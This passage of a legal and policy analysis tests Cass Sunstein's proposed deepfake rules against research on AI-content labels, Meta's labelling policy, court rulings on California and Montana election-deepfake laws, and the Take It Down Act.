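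All the images in those experiments were misleading, so they didn't test how labels affect honest posts. Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues (2025), in *That's another doom I haven't thought about*, asked 1,354 people in the US and the EU to judge 24 posts, which combined true and false claims with AI-generated and human-made images. When a false claim came with an AI image, a label raised the chance of a correct judgement from 82.1 to 84.9 percent. But participants in the groups with labels rejected more of the true claims that came with AI images and accepted more of the false claims that came with human-made ones. They seem to have taken a label as a sign that the claim was false, and a missing label as a sign that it was true. Overall, they were very slightly worse (by 0.05 standard deviations) at telling true claims from false ones than people who saw no labels.

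If the same holds for video, a platform that labels only videos made with AI will make other kinds of doctored video look more trustworthy. Sunstein had already objected to a Facebook rule that singled out AI, but on other grounds.

### Facebook's 2020 policy

On 6 January 2020, Facebook announced that it would remove manipulated videos that met two conditions. First, the video had been edited, beyond adjustments for clarity or quality, in ways that an average person would not notice and that would probably mislead people into thinking someone in it had said words they never said. Second, the video was a product of AI or machine learning and appeared authentic.

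Sunstein welcomed the rule as significant progress. He thought the first condition was close to his own test, and the rule was broader in one way because it did not require harm. But it covered only invented words, so it did not apply to a deepfake of a candidate using heroin or beating up a small child. Of his three examples of harmful deepfakes, it would probably have covered only the one of Philip Cross endorsing Hitler, and not those of the schoolgirl with her teacher or the drunken Attorney General.

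His other complaint was that the rule ignored simpler editing. In 2019 a video of Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the House of Representatives, circulated online after being slowed down without AI, which made her seem drunk or drugged. Sunstein argued that what matters is whether a video deceives people, not which technology its maker used. The Pelosi video falls into both gaps, because she did say the words, only faster, so the rule would have missed it even if Facebook had extended it to every editing technique. Facebook had a milder measure for videos the rule didn't cover. If independent fact-checkers rated one false, users would see a warning and the video would appear less often in their feeds.

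Sunstein asks more of platforms than of governments, mainly because the First Amendment does not bind platforms. A government has to show harm before it restricts a deepfake, but he thinks a platform can reasonably remove a deceptive one without showing harm. He also wants platforms to take down false statements about candidates, even in paid advertisements. He thinks they should voluntarily remove statements that would be libellous under the old common law, even without actual malice, if someone gives them sufficient proof.

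A platform cannot fine or imprison anyone, which is another reason to allow it more freedom. But it can still largely silence a speaker, and usually no court reviews its mistakes. When Fitch asked about dominant companies taking on powers like those of a state, Sunstein said he was agnostic about antitrust and preferred to consider falsehoods separately. His reply does not really address the worry, since his own proposals would add to those powers.

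### From removal to labels

Facebook's parent company, Meta, has since largely closed both of the gaps Sunstein identified in its written policy, but with a weaker remedy. In spring 2024 it announced "Made with AI" labels for images, video and audio, and a more prominent label for altered media that posed a particularly high risk of deceiving the public about something important. Dawn reported that the more prominent label would apply whether or not the maker had used AI. Meta would also stop removing manipulated media that broke none of its other rules. According to PYMNTS's *Meta to Label More AI-Generated Content, Remove Less*, the company said that the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its content decisions, had recommended a "less restrictive" approach. Loyola University Chicago compared versions of Meta's policy page and found that in July 2024 Meta moved the section on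 manipulated media from misinformation it removes to content it labels.

Under the new policy, the Pelosi video and the depiction of the candidate with the heroin could both get a prominent label. The Cross deepfake, which Facebook would have removed in 2020, could now stay up with a label unless it broke another rule. *Facebook and Instagram are making AI labels less prominent on edited content* reports that, for images people had edited with AI rather than generated by it, Meta later moved the label into a menu.

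A label can also help only if the platform applies it. In March 2026 the Oversight Board's *Board Calls for New Rules on Deceptive AI During Conflicts* criticised Meta for depending on users to declare their own AI videos, or on staff to escalate them for review, which seldom happens. The Board added that Meta properly labels only some of the output of its own AI tools. Meta had refused to remove the video in the case or to give it the high-risk label, according to *Meta faces fresh pressure to rethink AI content rules* (2026). The Board overturned that decision and recommended a separate rule for AI-generated content. Meta has to obey the Board's rulings on individual posts but can reject its advice on policy, so the ruling did not by itself replace the system of labels.

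Some members of the Oversight Board wanted every high-risk label to come with demotion or removal from recommendations. This would combine the two mildest responses on Sunstein's list and fits the experiments fairly well. If a label saying "AI-generated" barely affects what people share, the platform itself has to slow the video's spread.

### Jaffer's objections

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's review of *Liars*, its director, Jameel Jaffer, calls Sunstein's advice to platforms modest but reasonable. He is more worried about changes to the law, because he expects governments to abuse new powers over falsehood. He points to state legislatures that have restricted teaching about systemic racism in the name of fighting misinformation. He also thinks powerful people can already suppress true stories too easily. Devin Nunes, then a Republican congressman, sued journalists and the anonymous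 users behind two satirical Twitter accounts, one of which posed as his cow. For years, the film producer Harvey Weinstein used the threat of libel suits to hold off the reports that eventually ended his career.

Nunes and Weinstein did this while *Sullivan* was in force, so the actual malice rule did not stop them. Their threats presumably worked because a lawsuit is expensive and a defendant who loses might face a ruinous award. Sunstein's cap on damages would limit the award but not the legal fees. His other safeguards, an independent tribunal and a high burden of proof, help only after a case has begun, when the defendant is already paying lawyers.

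In his talk with Heller, Sunstein was willing to consider severe limits on suits by sitting officials. Such limits could have stopped Nunes, but not Weinstein, who held no office. They would also take a remedy away from some of the people Sunstein wants to help. His example in the talk was a false claim that Joe Biden, then president-elect, had battled heroin addiction for twenty years. Sunstein was inclined to let Biden obtain a correction even if the speaker had only been negligent, though he called it a hard case. One compromise would be to let sitting officials seek a correction but no money, and to make them pay the other side's costs if they lost. That might meet much of Jaffer's concern about officials, but Sunstein did not propose it in the talk.

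Jaffer's remaining complaint is that the book is too lenient on the powerful. It says little about official lies, such as the claim that Iraq was hiding weapons of mass destruction, and he thinks it treats social media companies as fighting falsehoods when they also help spread them, because their ranking algorithms can favour sensational posts. He has a point about governments, but it is hard to see which of Sunstein's remedies would help. Libel law cannot correct a falsehood like the claim about Iraq, and a law against official lies would rely on other officials to enforce it.

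The complaint about platforms is harder to answer. Sunstein recognizes the problem, and called platforms "misinformation machines" in his talk to Heller's audience. But his remedies deal with particular false posts, and even reduced circulation would apply only to statements already identified as false. None of them would change a ranking system that promotes shocking material in general.

Sunstein discloses in the book that he has consulted for Facebook, and Jaffer notes that the work touched on some of the issues the book discusses. Sunstein told Fitch that it came to no more than three days over six years, and that Facebook would not love much of what he had written. The work was brief, and notice and takedown would expose Facebook to lawsuits that Section 230 now blocks. So the book's emphasis more likely comes from Sunstein's starting point in libel law, which is built around holding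 a speaker responsible, and a ranking algorithm does not fit easily into that role.

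## AI-generated media and the courts

Texas and California passed the first state laws against election deepfakes in 2019, and more than twenty states now have one. Recent court rulings on these laws test Sunstein's claim that *Alvarez* leaves room to act against harmful deepfakes. This report, not Sunstein, applies his test to the cases below, as an illustration.

### The Harris parody and AB 2839

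In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, a conservative commentator known online as "Mr Reagan", posted a mock campaign advertisement for Kamala Harris, narrated by an AI imitation of her voice. Kohls's lawyers at the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute, in *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024), quote the fake Harris calling herself "the ultimate diversity hire". MediaPost's *Musk, Rumble And Others Battle California AG Over Deep Fake Law* also quotes her as saying she is the candidate because Joe Biden "finally exposed his senility at the debate". Kohls labelled the video as parody, but Elon Musk shared it on X without saying so. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, said it should be illegal. On 17 September he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls sued within minutes.

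One of the bills, AB 2839, applied to people who distributed fake audio or video during the 120 days before an election, if they knew it was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. The fake had to seem authentic to a reasonable person, show a candidate doing or saying something they had not, and be "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The law also covered fakes of election officials, ballots and voting machines that were likely to undermine confidence in the result. The state, or anyone who received the material, could ask a court to stop its distribution, and recipients could also seek damages.

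In August 2025 Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California permanently barred the state from enforcing AB 2839 against Kohls and two other plaintiffs, one of them the satirical website The Babylon Bee. His opinion, *Kohls v. Bonta* (2025), finds that the law discriminated by content, viewpoint and speaker. It singled out speech about elections, punished fakes that hurt a candidate but not fakes that helped one, and gave candidates and broadcasters easier rules than everyone else. Such laws face strict scrutiny, and California agreed that this test applied.

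Mendez accepted that the state has a compelling interest in protecting elections from deepfakes. He cited the phone calls before New Hampshire's 2024 primary in which a fake Biden voice urged people not to vote. But he thought AB 2839 covered far more speech than it needed to, because it required only that harm be likely and let almost anyone sue. He suggested narrower laws. One would cover only falsehoods that actually cause voter interference, coercion or intimidation, and another only false statements about when, where and how to vote. A third would allow suits only by candidates who had actually been harmed. Existing law, including defamation law, also gave people some protection.

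He also found the law too vague, because a fake's effect on a candidate's prospects depends on who sees it. A video in which a candidate calls for open borders might please her supporters and alienate other voters. At the hearing, the state's lawyer took no position on whether AB 2839 covered the Harris video.

### Alvarez and counterspeech

Mendez cited *Alvarez* for the rule that the First Amendment protects even knowing falsehoods, so intent to deceive voters was not enough to save the law. He also cited Breyer's concurrence to show that fraud requires someone to rely on the lie or suffer an injury. He did not need to consider Breyer's intermediate scrutiny, because both sides had accepted strict scrutiny. The ruling therefore leaves largely open whether the five Justices who rejected strict scrutiny in *Alvarez* would allow a law against deepfakes. Breyer's approach might not have helped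 California much anyway, since he warned in *Alvarez* that prosecuting political lies is particularly dangerous.

Mendez's ruling differs more clearly from Sunstein on counterspeech. California's expert called political deepfakes "sticky" and said that such misinformation spreads too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert pointed to Community Notes, which lets X's users add corrections to posts, and to Grok, X's chatbot. Mendez held that California had no substantial evidence that such alternatives would fail.

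Sunstein considers this much faith in counterspeech outdated, but his general principle puts the same burden on the government. A state could now make a stronger case by citing Clark and Lewandowsky's 2026 experiments, in which warnings only partly undid a deepfake's effect. It would also face contrary evidence from Christopher Lucas, one of the researchers behind the fake Elizabeth Warren scandal, who described widespread concern about the possible effects of deepfakes as "speculative". Alliance Defending Freedom relies on him later in the litigation, in its *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026).

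### The Harris parody under Sunstein's test

Sunstein's first condition is that the fake is neither reasonably obvious nor explicitly and prominently disclosed. Kohls labelled his post, and no real candidate would call herself a diversity hire in her own advertisement. A reasonable viewer would probably realise that the video was a joke, so the test protects it without reaching the second condition, serious embarrassment or harm to reputation. The video would probably have met that condition if viewers had believed it.

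Musk's repost is a slightly harder case. It carried no label, so its protection depends entirely on whether the joke is obvious. Mendez found that ordinary people had mistaken the plaintiffs' satire for real, and California had argued earlier in the case that a voter might have believed the Harris video. The test probably still protects the repost, because a reasonable person would recognize the joke from what the fake Harris says.

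The test therefore leads to the same result as the court's ruling, and it is less restrictive of satire than AB 2839 was. California required parody to carry a disclaimer in print so large it would often have filled the screen, which Mendez said "would kill the joke". Sunstein would require a label only where the fake is not already obvious.

But AB 2839 also used a reasonable-person standard, and the law still failed in court. Mendez thought the law could cover the Harris video because the voice sounded authentic, even though the words were absurd. If a judge read "reasonably obvious" in the same way, much of the parody that Sunstein wants to protect would be open to regulation.

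His harm condition is narrower than California's because it requires serious embarrassment or damage to reputation and does not mention electoral prospects. If only the person depicted could sue, a law based on it would avoid most of Mendez's objections to the tailoring of AB 2839. California already had a similar law, AB 730 (2019), which let candidates sue over deceptive fakes of themselves distributed with actual malice shortly before an election, and which exempted labelled fakes. Kohls did not challenge that law.

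The finding of viewpoint discrimination is a bigger problem for Sunstein. His test also restricts a fake that shames a candidate and permits one that flatters her. Libel law has the same asymmetry, but courts accept it because libel is a long-standing First Amendment exception. Sunstein deliberately covers fakes that are merely embarrassing, which fall outside that exception. He could remove the asymmetry by restricting flattering fakes as well, as his Dirty Tricks Act would, but then the law would cover more speech and be harder to defend as narrowly tailored.

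### Montana's altered flyers

A second case involves less obvious fakes. Accountability in State Government, a Montana political committee, used AI to alter photographs of candidates for its flyers. AI Challenge Watch's *Accountability in State Government v. Knudsen* reports that the committee added pride flags and preferred pronouns, among other things. Three candidates complained that the flyers broke SB 25, a 2025 state law that restricts deepfakes of candidates unless they carry a disclosure. Montana's Commissioner of Political Practices wrote to the committee that he was investigating. The committee and its treasurer, former Republican legislator Dan Bartel, sued in May 2026.

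On 16 September 2026 Judge Susan Watters granted the committee and Bartel a preliminary injunction. The commissioner had said he would dismiss the complaints, but she held that this did not end the case. She found that the law restricted speech based on content and viewpoint, and that it probably failed strict scrutiny because it was not narrowly tailored to the state's compelling interest in protecting elections. Lutey (2026) reports in *Federal court blocks Montana's AI campaign ad law* that the order let the committee run the AI advertising it had planned for the general election. The order protects only the committee and Bartel. Watters cited *Trump v. CASA* (2025), in which the Supreme Court told judges not to grant broader relief than the plaintiffs need.

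Unlike the Harris video, the flyers meet the first condition of Sunstein's test unless they carried a prominent disclosure. A pride flag in a photograph of a politician is plausible, so the alteration is not reasonably obvious.

The second condition, serious harm to reputation, is harder to apply. Supporting gay rights is nothing to be ashamed of, and most people would not think less of a candidate for it. But some voters would, and the committee presumably chose the flags for that reason. To find serious harm, a court would have to judge a candidate's reputation by those voters' disapproval. Sunstein might reply that anyone is harmed by appearing to endorse a position they do not hold. But then nearly every misattributed opinion would be harmful, and requiring the harm to be "serious" would exclude very little.

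The flyers probably do not meet the second condition, so they would remain protected under Sunstein's test. They resemble the false story about a candidate studying Marx in Moscow, which Sunstein placed under the Dirty Tricks Act. That Act would restrict the flyers if the committee knew they misrepresented the candidates, but it would face much the same objections that defeated Montana's law.

These two rulings reject laws broader than Sunstein's deepfake test, but they give little reason to expect that courts would uphold the Dirty Tricks Act. Lyons (2025), in *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*, calls the California decision a landmark, but district court rulings do not bind other courts, and Watters's order is only preliminary. The Alliance Defending Freedom brief also cites a January 2026 decision from Hawaii, in another case brought by The Babylon Bee.

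In Minnesota, Kohls and the state legislator Mary Franson are challenging a law that makes some election deepfakes a crime. A federal judge denied them a preliminary injunction in January 2025, partly because Kohls's labelled parodies did not seem to fall under the law. She did not decide whether the law was constitutional. The litigation continued, and the Liberty Justice Center mentions its recent brief against the law in *Rob Bonta Vows to Protect Californians From Thinking Satire is Real*. The Minnesota judge's reading of the parodies is closer than Mendez's to how Sunstein's test would treat them.

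### The platform law and Section 230

Newsom's other bill, AB 2655, applied to platforms with at least a million users in California. They had to give users a way to report deceptive election fakes, answer each report within 36 hours, remove the worst fakes within 72 hours, and label others. Candidates and officials could ask a court to force a platform to comply.

In August 2025, Mendez blocked this law too, but on Section 230 grounds. As the *Answering Brief of Plaintiff-Appellee X Corp* (2026) explains, he reasoned that removing posts is what publishers do and that labelling them is similar to editing, so a state cannot make platforms liable for failing to remove or label other people's posts. He did not rule on the First Amendment arguments. His order protects X and the video platform Rumble, and California then agreed not to enforce the law against any other service that Section 230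 covers.

California appealed to the Ninth Circuit in September 2025 and filed its opening brief in January 2026. It argues that AB 2655 does not treat platforms as publishers, because the law gives them no choice about what to remove. X Corp. and the other plaintiffs filed their briefs in March 2026, and X replies that Section 230 forbids taking away a publisher's choice. If the court overturns the judgment, California's promise not to enforce the law lapses and the First Amendment arguments become relevant again.

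The ruling supports Sunstein's view that notice and takedown would need an act of Congress. It also shows how hard platforms would find it to meet that duty for political deepfakes. Mendez noted that at least 866 people counted as candidates in the 2026 elections, and that the law might also cover several hundred thousand elected officials nationwide. No platform can know what all of them have or have not said. Sunstein would reduce the burden by requiring removal only after proper notice and where no reasonable doubt remained. But a candidate's denial isn't proof, and 36 hours is little time to check whether it is true.

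### The Take It Down Act

Congress has imposed such a duty for sexual images. The Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, makes it a federal crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent. It covers real images and "digital forgeries", which it defines as intimate depictions that a reasonable person would find "indistinguishable from an authentic visual depiction". Publishing a forgery of an adult can bring up to two years in prison. Prosecutors must show that the publisher intended to cause harm or did cause it, and that the image was not a matter of public concern.

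Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request from the person depicted, and to make reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. The request must include a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a statement of good-faith belief that the person did not consent. The Federal Trade Commission, the national consumer protection agency, enforces the duty and can seek civil penalties. The Act does not let victims sue platforms.

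| | How convincing the fake must be | Harm required | Who can act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunstein's test | Not reasonably obvious or prominently disclosed | Serious embarrassment or harm to reputation | A commission, or the victim in a civil suit |
| AB 2839 | Appears authentic to a reasonable person | Likely harm to reputation or electoral prospects, or to confidence in the result | The state or any recipient |
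| Take It Down Act, crime involving an adult | Indistinguishable from an authentic image | Intended or actual harm | Federal prosecutors |
| Take It Down Act, removal | Indistinguishable from an authentic image | None beyond the lack of consent | The victim by request, then the Federal Trade Commission |

The removal duty is close to what Sunstein proposed for libel, but the person complaining does not need a court ruling or proof beyond reasonable doubt. Requiring less is easier to justify for sexual images than for libel, because a moderator can see that an image is intimate without investigating whether the event took place. The main thing the moderator cannot see is whether the complainant consented, which she knows herself.

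The Act also moves partway towards Franks and Waldman's position by making consent central. But its definition of a forgery still depends on realism, so it is unclear whether the Act covers the labelled fakes that Sunstein's test would protect. Judges might decide that a label makes an image distinguishable from a real one, or that the label doesn't change the image itself.

Before the Take It Down Act passed, civil liberties groups, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, warned that people would use it to remove lawful material. Copyright law penalises people who knowingly send false notices and lets users contest a removal, but the Act does neither. The Act also protects platforms that remove too much in good faith. Its exception for matters of public concern applies to the crime but not to the removal duty, so the duty is more vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. The highest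 courts of Vermont and Minnesota have upheld state laws against sharing real intimate images without consent, even under strict scrutiny. But a fake reveals no true secret, so a court would have to extend their reasoning from privacy to dignity or reputation.

### Makers nobody can find and people who share in good faith

Fines and lawsuits require a defendant. Investigators had one for the fake Biden calls in New Hampshire partly by luck. Paul Carpenter, a magician, told NBC News that he had made the recording for the political consultant Steve Kramer in under twenty minutes, for about a dollar. The Federal Communications Commission fined Kramer $6 million, but in 2025 a New Hampshire jury acquitted him of the state criminal charges. Someone who makes a fake alone and posts it from an anonymous account may leave no witness, and someone abroad may be out of reach even if investigators identify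 him.

Campaigns are easier to find, but they often don't disclose their use of AI. *Fortune* reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project had found 220 midterm election videos made at least partly with AI by 11 October, and that more than 70 percent did not disclose it (*Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads*).

Platforms can take down a deepfake without knowing who made it, but the ease of generating new versions weakens this remedy too. The Take It Down Act requires platforms to look only for identical copies, and a maker can produce a slightly different version in seconds. AB 2655 would have covered "substantially similar" material, a standard that is harder to evade but also more likely to catch a news report or parody that uses the same footage.

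Sunstein's deepfake test does not address people who share a fake believing it to be real. As fakes improve, they can do more harm, but more of the people who share them will be making a reasonable mistake, so penalties will reach fewer of those responsible for spreading them. Lowering the standard to negligence would reach more of these people, but it would also discourage people from sharing genuine footage. Someone with a real video of a senator taking a bribe might not post it because they could not be sure it was real.

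Fines are therefore best limited, as they were under AB 2839, to people who know that a video is fake or recklessly ignore signs that it is. For everyone else, the remedy would be removal or a correction, without a finding of fault. Sunstein's proposals allow for this division, but it leaves most of the enforcement to the platforms.
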